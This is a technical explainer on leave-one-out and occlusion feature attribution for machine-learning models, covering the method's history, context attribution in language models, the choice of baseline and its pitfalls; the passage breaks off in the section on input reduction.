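# Leave-one-out and occlusion feature attribution in deep models: what the scores measure, what they cost and where they fail

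## How leave-one-out and occlusion work

Leave-one-out attribution scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by removing only that part, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. When the part is a region of an image and the analyst covers it with a patch, the method is called occlusion. Both methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to explain individual outputs of models that are too complicated to understand from their parameters.

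*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained network as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, the score on which the decision rests. The method needs only this description of the model. In a medical setting, the list might hold a patient's clinical measurements and the score might be the evidence for some condition. In a deep network, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using weights that are set during training and fixed afterwards, then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as turning negative numbers into zero. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, and an attribution explains one of them at a time.

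A feature is any part of the input that gets its own score, and the analyst decides what the parts are. In a table of patients, a feature might be age. In an image it might be a pixel or a square patch, and in a text it might be a word, a sentence or a whole document. The choice of unit limits how detailed the explanation can be, since an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels but only 196 squares of 16 by 16. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each feature mattered to the chosen output. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap in the shape of the image, often with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

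A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one, so the analyst has to replace a removed feature with a stand-in value, called the baseline. The baseline can be zero, a flat grey, a blur or the average over a dataset, and the choice affects the scores. Text is a partial exception, because the analyst can delete a word and close the gap.

### The procedure

With the output, the features and the baseline settled, the algorithm runs as follows.

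1. Run the model on the full input and record the output.
2. Replace one feature with its baseline value, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Run the model on the altered input.
4. Subtract the new output from the recorded one. The difference is the feature's leave-one-out score.
5. Restore the feature and repeat from step 2 with the next one, until every feature has a score.

A positive score means that the output fell when the feature was removed, and a negative score means that it rose. Step 5 restores each feature before the next is removed, so no two features are ever missing at the same time. The procedure doesn't use the model's weights, so it works just as well on a model that an outsider can query but not inspect. It requires one forward pass per feature, plus one for the full input.

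A little notation from the theory of cooperative games makes this compact, and it will also fit the rival methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's mathematics, write N for the set of all features and S for any selection from it. The symbol v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are present and the rest sit at their baseline. So v(N) is the output on the full input, and v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the output when every feature is at baseline. The leave-one-out score is then

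score of feature i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The definition of v includes a choice of baseline, which the formula does not show, so two analysts who use different baselines are working with different functions v.

### A linear example

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by starting from 1, adding 2 for each year in the present job, adding 3 for each thousand in savings, and subtracting 1 for each missed payment. An applicant with 4 years in the job, 2 thousand in savings and 5 missed payments scores 1 + 8 + 6 − 5 = 10. With a baseline of zero for all three features, the procedure gives the following results.

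| Feature removed | Output without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 2 | 8 |
| Savings | 4 | 6 |
| Missed payments | 15 | −5 |

The three scores sum to 9, which is the output on the full input, 10, minus the output with every feature at baseline, 1. This property is called completeness. The scores for job and savings also sum to 14, which is how far the output falls, from 10 to −4, when both are removed together. Leave-one-out evaluates only four of the eight possible selections S of three features, but in this example those four outputs are enough to work out the other four.

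Each score in the table is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, not the weight alone. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the weights and pick the second. But if the investor had already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Leave-one-out measures these contributions to the final capital.

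Ancona and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out scores in every group of features sum to the effect of removing the whole group at once if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. Deep networks are nonlinear by design, though some come close to linear in practice. A very shallow network that the team trained to classify film reviews behaved almost as if each word contributed independently of the others.

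### Where the method came from

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace it to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that respect. They count 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and sort them by how they remove features, what model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results into scores. Occlusion makes about the simplest choice each time, since it replaces features with zeros, examines a single prediction and removes features individually.

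Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published an early version of leave-one-out for tabular data in 2008. They explained a classifier's prediction for one case by omitting one attribute value at a time and recording how the prediction changed.

Occlusion in images goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network that labels a photograph correctly has located the object or is relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. They concluded from a handful of pictures that the network was locating objects.

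In a second photograph from the same study, the strongest feature detector in one of the network's upper layers responded to lettering on a car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking only at the strongest internal feature may therefore not show which part of the image most affects the output. Zeiler and Fergus found this difference by tracking the detector and the final output separately as the square moved.

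Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words from sentences in film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label (the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it), averaged over all test sentences that contained the word. "Greatest" scored about 9.5 in a network that reads the sentence in both directions and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network, an older and simpler design. They also erased other things, including single dimensions of the vectors that represent words and units in hidden layers.

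Some of their scores were negative, meaning that the network did better without the word, and they used these scores to find errors. Erasing "bonehead" improved the prediction for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive line. Erasing "revelatory" also helped in a sentence that calls a film flat but praises one performance. In both cases, the rest of the sentence cancels or reverses the word's usual sentiment, and the network had missed this.

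Genomics researchers use nearly the same procedure, called in-silico mutagenesis. It is modeled on saturation mutagenesis, a laboratory experiment in which biologists make every possible single-letter change to a stretch of DNA and measure the effect of each. In *Basset*, Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) replaced the experiment with a neural network that reads 600 letters of DNA and predicts, for each of 164 cell types, how likely that stretch is to be open to the proteins that switch genes on and off. They changed each letter in turn to each of the three alternatives and ran the network again. Each position received a loss score, the largest fall in the prediction that any change there produced, and a gain score, the largest rise. Because each letter is replaced rather than removed, there are three differences per position, where strict leave-one-out has one. In a region that is open in embryonic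 stem cells, high loss scores picked out the binding site of a well-known group of proteins, AP-1, and separate laboratory data confirmed that AP-1 proteins bind there.

### Present uses

All of these lines of work are still active. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that reads a million letters of DNA at once, is far larger than Basset, but Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, still use in-silico mutagenesis to find which letters drive a prediction. When they applied it to one segment of the gene U2SURP and its surroundings, they found recognisable signals for splicing, the cutting and joining that turns raw RNA into a usable message. In medical imaging, the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes occlusion as common in research on prostate cancer and other tissue-slide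 tasks.

Occlusion also works on inputs other than images and text. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) slides a window along the voltage signal of an electricity grid and replaces the covered segment with a baseline value. The window is 64 samples long, which is exactly one cycle of the 50-hertz supply at the sampling rate used. This is the shortest window that removes a full period of a repeating disturbance. A shorter one would cut a cycle partway through, and the classifier's response would mix evidence of the disturbance with side effects of the cut.

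The newest large use is context attribution, which traces a language model's response back to the material in its prompt. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. The user can see which documents the system fetched, but not which of them shaped the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, divide the context into sources, each a continuous piece of text such as a sentence, a paragraph or a document. A source's score is the log-probability the model assigns to its original response with all sources present, minus the log-probability it assigns to that response with the source deleted. Both values are for the original response, so the model does not have to write a new one. If a response has probability 0.2 with a document in the prompt and 0.02 without it, the document's score is the natural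 logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for such scores: crediting sources, finding context that can safely be cut, and detecting some attacks that plant text in the prompt. Another use is to separate what a model took from the prompt from what it had already learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) does this by discarding the negative scores and dividing each positive score by the total of the positive scores. A segment counts as real support from the context if its share is at least as large as an even split would give it. The method attributes the other segments mainly to knowledge stored in the model's weights. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference between two forward passes, and whether it is justified depends on what a leave-one-out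 score can detect when several segments bear on the same answer.

### Two toy functions

This is hard to settle on real networks because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, when an attribution looks wrong it is hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Functions small enough to work out by hand avoid this problem, and we can learn a lot from two of them. Each takes two inputs, x1 and x2. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is 0 for both features.

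The first function is min(1, x1 + x2), which adds the inputs and caps the sum at 1. The output is 1 if either or both inputs are present, and 0 if neither is. A language model behaves roughly like this when two documents in its prompt state the same date and the question asks for that date.

The second is x1 × x2, which is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. It corresponds to a prompt in which one document names the winner of a prize, another gives that person's birthplace, and the question asks where the winner was born.

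## What a leave-one-out score measures

For the second toy function, x1 × x2, the procedure gives each input a score of 1, because removing either input alone reduces the output from 1 to 0. A leave-one-out score measures necessity, where a feature is necessary for an output if removing it changes that output while every other feature keeps its actual value. The score is the size of the change.

In the stricter sense used in logic, A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes this a matter of degree by defining the necessity of x for y as the probability of x among the cases where y holds. Leave-one-out tests necessity only for the input being explained. A dog's face may be necessary in this sense for the label of one photograph even if the network correctly labels many photographs of dogs seen from behind.

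The score also depends on the replacement value, because leave-one-out tries only one. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to anyone under 21, and an analyst explains its approval of a 40-year-old by replacing the applicant's age with the average, 45. The score for age is zero, although an age of 19 would have led to a refusal. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes a broader test of necessity, in which an algorithm changes only one feature to various other values and the analyst counts how often the decision flips.

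### The case for the score

Liu and colleagues call the leave-one-out score perhaps the "simplest and most interpretable notion of importance" for the sources in a prompt. The analyst changes the input and records what the model does, so the score requires no theory about how to divide credit between features, and anyone with the same model can check it with two forward passes. It also fits the way people explain events. Covert and colleagues note that psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for imagining an event away to see whether the outcome would have changed, and that this reasoning appears in several theories of how people identify causes.

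Leave-one-out needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any type of model, including decision trees and neural networks. But the analyst must have access to the right output, which for context attribution is usually a log-probability. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, note that closed frontier models do not expose the log-probabilities they need. Without them, an analyst can still check whether the written answer changes, but this is a much coarser measurement.

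Even when the exact scores take too much computation, researchers often treat them as the correct answer that a faster method should approximate. Liu and colleagues do this, as do Liaw and colleagues, whose algorithm has a proven limit on how far its estimates can differ from the leave-one-out values.

Ancona and colleagues tested leave-one-out on a network that recognises handwritten digits by removing pixels from an image of a zero, highest scores first. At first, the network's output fell faster with the leave-one-out ranking than with the ranking from Integrated Gradients, another attribution method. After about 20 pixels the order reversed. They argue that leave-one-out better explains each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many features together. One image is thin evidence, but the result gives some support to leave-one-out as a measure of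 single features. It also fits the definition, since the score is the exact effect of removing a pixel from the intact image, which may differ from the effect of removing it after others are gone.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of features is sufficient for an output if the model still produces that output when every other feature is at baseline. To test whether one feature is sufficient, the analyst starts with all features at baseline and restores that one. The effect of restoring feature i is v(i alone) − v(∅), whereas the leave-one-out score is v(N) − v(N without i).

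Suppose x1 and x2 are both 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0. For x1 × x2, removing x1 changes the output by 1, but including x1 alone changes it by 0. Similarly, a document that names a prize winner may be necessary for answering where the winner was born, but it doesn't give the birthplace. For min(1, x1 + x2), removing x1 changes the output by 0 and including it alone changes it by 1. A leave-one-out score, whether high or low, is therefore no evidence of whether the feature could support the output alone.

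The same distinction applies to image regions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal, who distinguished the smallest region that preserves a prediction by itself from the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a necessity score and a sufficiency score to teach a language model to cite its sources. The necessity score is the log-probability of a statement given the whole context, minus its log-probability without the cited sentences. This is a leave-one-out score that treats the cited sentences as one feature. The sufficiency score is the statement's log-probability given only the cited sentences, minus its log-probability given the whole context. Suppose a statement has probability 0.2 with the whole context, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.25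 with only those sentences, because the rest of the context was a distraction. The necessity score is ln(0.2/0.02), about 2.30, and the sufficiency score is ln(0.25/0.2), about 0.22.

When Chuang and colleagues add the two scores, the term for the whole context cancels. The sum then compares the cited sentences alone with the context without them, and here it is ln(0.25/0.02), about 2.53. They used this sum both to choose among candidate citations and to train the model, which together raised its average citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. The benchmark measures how well the cited text supports the statement, so the gain does not show which sentences the model relied on.

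### The gradient

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves infinitesimally from its actual value. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the feature moves all the way to its baseline, so the two scores can be completely different.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example still adds 3 points for each thousand dollars of savings, but only up to 12 points. An applicant with $6,000 is past that limit, so one dollar more or less doesn't change the total, and the gradient is zero. Removing the savings lowers the total by 12 points, so the leave-one-out score is 12.

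Ancona and colleagues give a formula that connects the two quantities. With a baseline of zero,

score of feature i = xi × ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

where g(α) is the gradient for feature i when that feature sits at the fraction α of its actual value and all the other features stay where they are. The integral is the average gradient as the feature alone moves from baseline to its value. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along one axis: adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. For any other baseline, the multiplier is the distance from the baseline instead of xi. In the savings example, the slope is 3 for the first 4 thousand and 0 for the last 2 thousand, which averages to 2, and 6 × 2 = 12.

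Liaw and colleagues relate the quantities differently, by writing the effect of a deletion as a Taylor series around the full prompt. The gradient supplies only the first term. For the function x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6, so the first term predicts that removing x will lower the output by 18. The second term adds back 9, so the output actually falls by 9. The gradient overstates the effect here, whereas it missed the effect entirely in the savings example.

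In a linear model the slope is constant, so the average gradient is the weight. For the two investments described earlier, the gradients are the multipliers, 1.05 and 10, and the leave-one-out scores are the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. The gradient is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how to alter the input, including an attacker looking for a tiny change that fools a classifier. Other writers, including Covert and colleagues, use "global" for an explanation of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and "local" for an explanation of one prediction, such as a leave-one-out score.

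The leave-one-out score needs only the model's outputs with and without a word, but the integral also needs the stages in between. These are harder to define for text, because a word is normally either in the prompt or out of it. Liaw and colleagues create them by gradually masking the model's attention to a token (a word or piece of a word), and they note that researchers have not agreed on a single method.

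### Shares of the output

The scores for x1 × x2 sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1 between the baseline and the full input. Each input's score equals the entire rise, so the scores can't be read as shares of it.

Covert and colleagues explain this through cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. A player's contribution depends on who has already joined. Leave-one-out counts only what a feature contributes when it joins last. If a task succeeds only when all ten players take part, each player turns failure into success by joining last and receives full credit, so the scores sum to ten times the value of the task.

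Dividing each score by the sum of the scores makes them add up to 100%, but the percentages can still mislead. Take the function x1 × x2 + x3 with all three inputs at 1, which gives an output of 2. Removing any one input lowers the output by 1, so each input gets a third of the credit after division. The first two inputs together get two thirds, but removing both lowers the output by only half.

### Usefulness for training

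Statisticians use a method with a similar name, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input variable. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it to measure a variable's importance without assuming that the model is correct. The analyst trains the model once with the variable and once without it, then compares the two models' errors on new data. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes the LOCO value as the loss of the model trained without the variable minus the loss of the model trained with it, averaged over a test set. A positive value means that training without the variable gave worse predictions.

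*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) places occlusion and LOCO in the same broad family of removal methods. Occlusion replaces a feature with a baseline and measures the change in one output of a fixed model. LOCO retrains the model without the feature and measures the change in prediction error over a dataset, so it needs the correct answers as well as the model's outputs.

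Suppose a café predicts ice-cream sales from two thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and its trained model multiplies the Celsius reading by 10 and ignores the other. At 20 degrees Celsius the prediction is 200. Replacing the Celsius reading with a baseline of zero lowers the prediction to zero, so the reading's leave-one-out score is 200. Its LOCO value is zero, because a model trained without it can learn to convert the Fahrenheit reading and predict just as well. The two measures can also have opposite signs. If a model has overfitted to a column of random numbers, removing today's number may lower the prediction and give a positive leave-one-out score, but retraining without the column reduces the error and gives a negative LOCO value.

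LOCO may be more useful than a leave-one-out score for someone using the data to study the world. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, if both models are optimal for a standard loss such as squared error, a nonzero LOCO value means that the variable and the target are statistically dependent even when all the other variables are known. A leave-one-out score does not support this conclusion. LOCO also has a counterpart for sufficiency, which trains a model on a single variable and compares it with a model that has no variables. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, calls this method leave-one-covariate-in.

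### What follows from a score of zero

People often read a zero score as proof that the feature played no part in the output. Written out, the argument goes like this.

1. If a feature mattered to the output, it made a difference to the output.
2. If a feature made a difference, removing it alone changes the output.
3. Removing this feature alone did not change the output.
4. So this feature did not matter.

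The argument is valid, and the analyst has measured the third premise directly. Some people might dispute the first premise, since a word could raise a score through one part of a network and lower it equally through another. The second premise is the main problem, because it holds only if nothing else could take the feature's place, and a leave-one-out score doesn't show whether that is so. Suppose a hospital runs on mains power and has a generator that starts whenever the mains fails. If an engineer cuts the mains, the lights stay on, even though the mains had been powering them. The condition also fails for the toy function min(1, x1 + x2) and for any document that states a fact twice. For this reason, *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an answer's need for one region from its dependence on the fact printed there.

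In context attribution, a model's memory can also substitute for a document. The method that assigns low-scoring segments to the model's stored knowledge relies on the argument above, and also infers that if the answer didn't come from the segment, it came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind support that inference. They chose questions where the model's answer contained a number, often a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. They counted an answer with the false number as coming from the passages and an answer with the original number as coming from memory.

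Leave-one-out scores poorly separated answers taken from the passages from answers given from memory. They reached 0.54 to 0.67 on six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues think this is because the model can often produce the same value from the remaining passages or from memory, so removing a passage causes only a small drop whichever source the model used. The models were fairly small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and each gave between 6 and 70 answers from memory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

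Another of their results is more damaging to the inference that an answer came from memory if it survives removal of the passages. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, so an analyst who tested only removal would attribute all 220 answers to memory. But when the passages contained a false number, the model followed them in 191 of those cases.

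A developer who wants a shorter prompt can delete one document with a score of zero without changing the probability of that response. Deleting two such documents at once is riskier, because the response may depend on having at least one of them.

To interpret a large score as the effect of losing a feature, we have to assume that the loss itself changed the output, rather than the grey square or row of zeros that the analyst put in the feature's place. We don't have to assume that the feature had no substitutes, since the output did change when it was removed.

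## What it means to remove a feature

An analyst removes a feature by replacing it with a baseline, but some baselines remove it more completely than others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, say that a feature is truly removed only if its original value has no influence on the output. A flat grey patch meets this condition because it is the same whatever pixels it replaces, but a blurred patch doesn't because its colours come from those pixels.

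### Three choices

Covert and colleagues sort removal methods by three choices: what replaces the removed features, which model behaviour to examine and how to summarise the results. An analyst can change each choice independently, and for each one there is a method similar to occlusion that chooses differently.

| Method | Replacement | Behaviour examined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing the feature alone |
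| Prediction difference analysis | Average over plausible values | Prediction | Effect of removing the feature alone |
| CXPlain | Zeros | Error of the prediction | Effect of removing the feature alone |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output when the feature is present |

The term "leave-one-out" fixes only the last column, so it covers the first three methods.

CXPlain compares the prediction with the correct answer, which can reverse the sign of a score. If a network mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, the sand has a positive occlusion score for "camel" because covering it lowers the "camel" output. CXPlain gives the sand a negative score because the network's error is smaller without it.

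In each run, RISE hides a random set of features, half of them on average. A feature's score is the mean output over the runs in which it was present. The score of x1 is 1 for min(1, x1 + x2) and 1/2 for x1 × x2. An irrelevant third input would score 3/4 with the first function and 1/4 with the second, so x1 scores 1/4 higher than an irrelevant input in both cases. Leave-one-out gives x1 a score of 0 for the first function and 1 for the second. Both methods use the same model and input and replace hidden features with zeros, so they differ only in how they summarize the outputs.

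### Replacements for pixels

Zero is the usual baseline. Ancona and colleagues partly justify it by showing that an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class if the network's layers add no constants and its nonlinear steps map zero to zero. In practice, the output is often close to zero even when the layers do add constants. But this argument concerns an all-zero input, and leave-one-out sets only one feature to zero.

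The meaning of zero also depends on how the analyst scaled the image. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1, which made zero a mid-grey. Removing a pixel from the empty centre of a handwritten "0" therefore meant painting it grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is black, and every pixel of a perfectly black cat gets a score of zero because the replacement changes nothing. Ancona and colleagues describe this as an ambiguity, because the same number can stand for a missing feature or be a real value. Replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour causes the same problem for pixels that are already that colour.

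Blurring avoids sharp edges and unnatural colours, but it leaves some information behind. Covert and colleagues note that it does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A blurred region's score is therefore likely to be too low if the network relies on overall shape, and more accurate if it relies on fine texture.

Inpainting fills the gap with content from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The result looks natural, but the score also depends on what the model generates. If a dog's ear is removed and the rest of the head is visible, a good model will probably generate another ear. The output will then hardly change, however much the classifier relied on the original ear.

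Prediction difference analysis (Zintgraf et al., 2017) averages the prediction over many plausible contents for the patch, estimated from the pixels that border it. Ancona and colleagues considered the method extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline, and they used plain occlusion in their comparisons.

### Independent and conditional replacement

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the main options as one formula:

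v(S) = average of f(features in S, replacements), with the replacements drawn from a distribution q

Here f is the model. With a fixed baseline, q always returns the same value. With marginal replacement, q returns values as they occur in the data as a whole, regardless of the remaining features. With conditional replacement, q returns only values that fit the remaining features.

The toy functions show how much this matters. Suppose that both inputs are 1 in half of all cases and both are 0 in the other half. The input to explain is still (1, 1).

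| How x1 is removed | Score for min(1, x1 + x2) | Score for x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal replacement | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional replacement | 0 | 0 |

Marginal replacement sets x1 to 1 half of the time, so the average of x1 × x2 is 1/2 and the score is 1/2. With conditional replacement, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the replacement always equals the original value and the score is zero, even though the function multiplies by x1.

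The same happens with the café's model, which multiplies the Celsius reading by 10 and ignores the Fahrenheit one. If the average day is 12 degrees Celsius and today is 20, marginal replacement gives the Celsius reading a score of 200 − 120 = 80. Conditional replacement gives it zero, because the Fahrenheit reading of 68 degrees implies 20 degrees Celsius. Conditional replacement also makes the Fahrenheit reading look sufficient. If both readings start out missing, restoring the Fahrenheit one raises the output from 120 to 200, although the model never uses it.

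There are still serious arguments for conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets us interpret every removal method as a measure of the information in a feature. It also never tests the model on impossible combinations of values, such as a single temperature recorded as both 20 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

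Lin and colleagues prove that conditional replacement gives two models the same attributions if the models agree on every realistic input. A fixed baseline or marginal replacement may give them different attributions, because these methods also depend on how the models behave on unrealistic inputs. A dishonest lender could exploit this with a model that uses a protected characteristic for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule for combinations of values that no applicant has. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that hid a model's reliance on sensitive features from two popular removal methods in a similar way, and later work that exposed the reliance with conditional replacement.

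Conditional replacement requires the analyst to estimate which values fit the remaining features, and Lin and colleagues note that this is more complex and more prone to error than the alternatives. The results can also be less stable. Let L be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, v(S) can't change faster than L. With conditional replacement, the limit is L + 2BM, where B is the output's maximum size and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the remaining ones change. M is zero if the features are independent, which makes the limits equal, but it can be large if one feature is nearly a combination of the others.

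The choice between the two kinds of replacement depends on what the analyst wants to know. Conditional replacement is unsuitable for finding which inputs a model's calculation uses, since it gave zero to the only thermometer that the café's model uses. It does show what a feature adds to the information in the others. Leave-one-covariate-out measures something similar by retraining the model, and the Celsius thermometer scores zero there too.

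### When the input looks strange

A fixed baseline, such as a black square, doesn't restore the removed information, but the replacement itself may change the output because hardly any training photographs contain such a square.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand classes. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token that records its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the analyst can drop some without replacing them. Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from the transformer and blacked out the same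 patches for the ResNet.

The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. When half of each image was black, the predictions clustered on a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to their pattern. With a quarter of the image gone, most of its wrong predictions had little to do with the original subject. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when they did change, it was usually to a related class.

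Filling the removed areas with the average colour, a random colour for each image or random noise biased the ResNet about as much as black did. Blurring reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise images that Jain and colleagues had blurred all over, so some of the improvement may come from the information that remained.

Jain and colleagues also checked the effect on explanations using LIME, which switches off random groups of regions, records the outputs and fits a linear formula that gives each region a weight. They ran it with eight different baseline colours. For the ResNet, the top regions under different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. The transformer's explanations can't vary with the colour, because dropping a token involves no colour, but this consistency doesn't prove that they are right.

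Dropping tokens might also disrupt a transformer's predictions if it was trained only on complete images. To test this, the team retrained both networks with half of the patches removed. The ResNet became much more stable, but the transformer hardly changed, which suggests that it could already handle missing patches. The architecture also accounts for part of the difference, since the transformer did better than the ResNet even with blacked-out patches.

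These experiments removed many patches at once, 75 of the 196 in some published examples. Leave-one-out covers one patch, about half a percent of the image, and a network's reaction to a single black square is probably much smaller. But the real effect of losing one patch is usually small too, so the reaction to the square could still be a large part of the score. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with a different baseline and distrust any score that changes much.

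The strength of the objection depends on the kind of input. In-silico mutagenesis replaces one letter of DNA with another, which still gives a possible DNA sequence. A prompt with four retrieved documents instead of five is still an ordinary prompt. Deleting one word from a sentence is a less natural change, and researchers do this in several ways.

### Replacements for words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to replace words in the input to language models.

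| Replacement | What it does | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Takes the word out and closes the gap | Later words move to new positions, and the grammar may break |
| Mask token | Puts a special symbol in the word's place | The symbol may be absent from the data for the task |
| Zero vector | Replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros | The zeros represent no actual word |
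| Attention mask | Stops the model from using the word when it processes the others | A position has no content |
| Language-model samples | Averages over words that another model proposes | The new words may restore or reverse the meaning |

They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews and, separately, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten copies of each model per task. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured how far accuracy fell. Every replacement method removed the same words, so they attributed any difference in accuracy between methods to how unusual each one made the input.

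Attention masks and mask tokens worked best. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masks. BERT's success with mask tokens makes sense, because its pretraining consists largely of predicting the words they replace.

Accuracy with language-model samples was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. These samples should produce the most natural sentences of all, so the gap is more likely to come from new evidence they add than from unusual inputs. If the missing word in "a truly ___ film" was "dreadful", a language model may well propose "great", and the classifier will respond to it. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from misleading content as well as from an unusual input, and Hase and colleagues' measure doesn't separate the two.

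They also questioned the usual statement of the objection, that an analyst can't tell whether the output fell because the altered input was strange to the model or because information was lost. They argued that this ambiguity doesn't exist for a single trained model, because replacing the feature changed that model's output. A model to which the altered input was not strange would be a different model with different training.

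In their view, the real problem is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random initial weights. Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, so each word's score is the output for that word minus the output for the mask token, which the training data did not constrain. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a positive probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The word's score is then 0.45 in one model and 0.05 in the other, although the two may agree on every real word.

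This argument seems right to me in substance, and the fault it identifies is in how the score is interpreted. Both scores correctly describe how their models behave, but the difference between them gives no information about what either model learned about "excellent".

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each example with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The differences between replacements almost disappeared.

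Training with missing features doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished model, and it changes what the score measures. Covert and colleagues note that a classifier trained this way, with the standard classification loss, learns to estimate the probability of each label from the remaining features alone. This is close to conditional replacement, so the model can recover a removed feature's information from the features that remain. If the café trained its model with readings missing at random, the model would learn to use the Fahrenheit thermometer whenever the Celsius reading was absent.

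### Input reduction

A model's output can also stay the same when an unusual input ought to change it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients, which in their tests picked the same words as leave-one-out.

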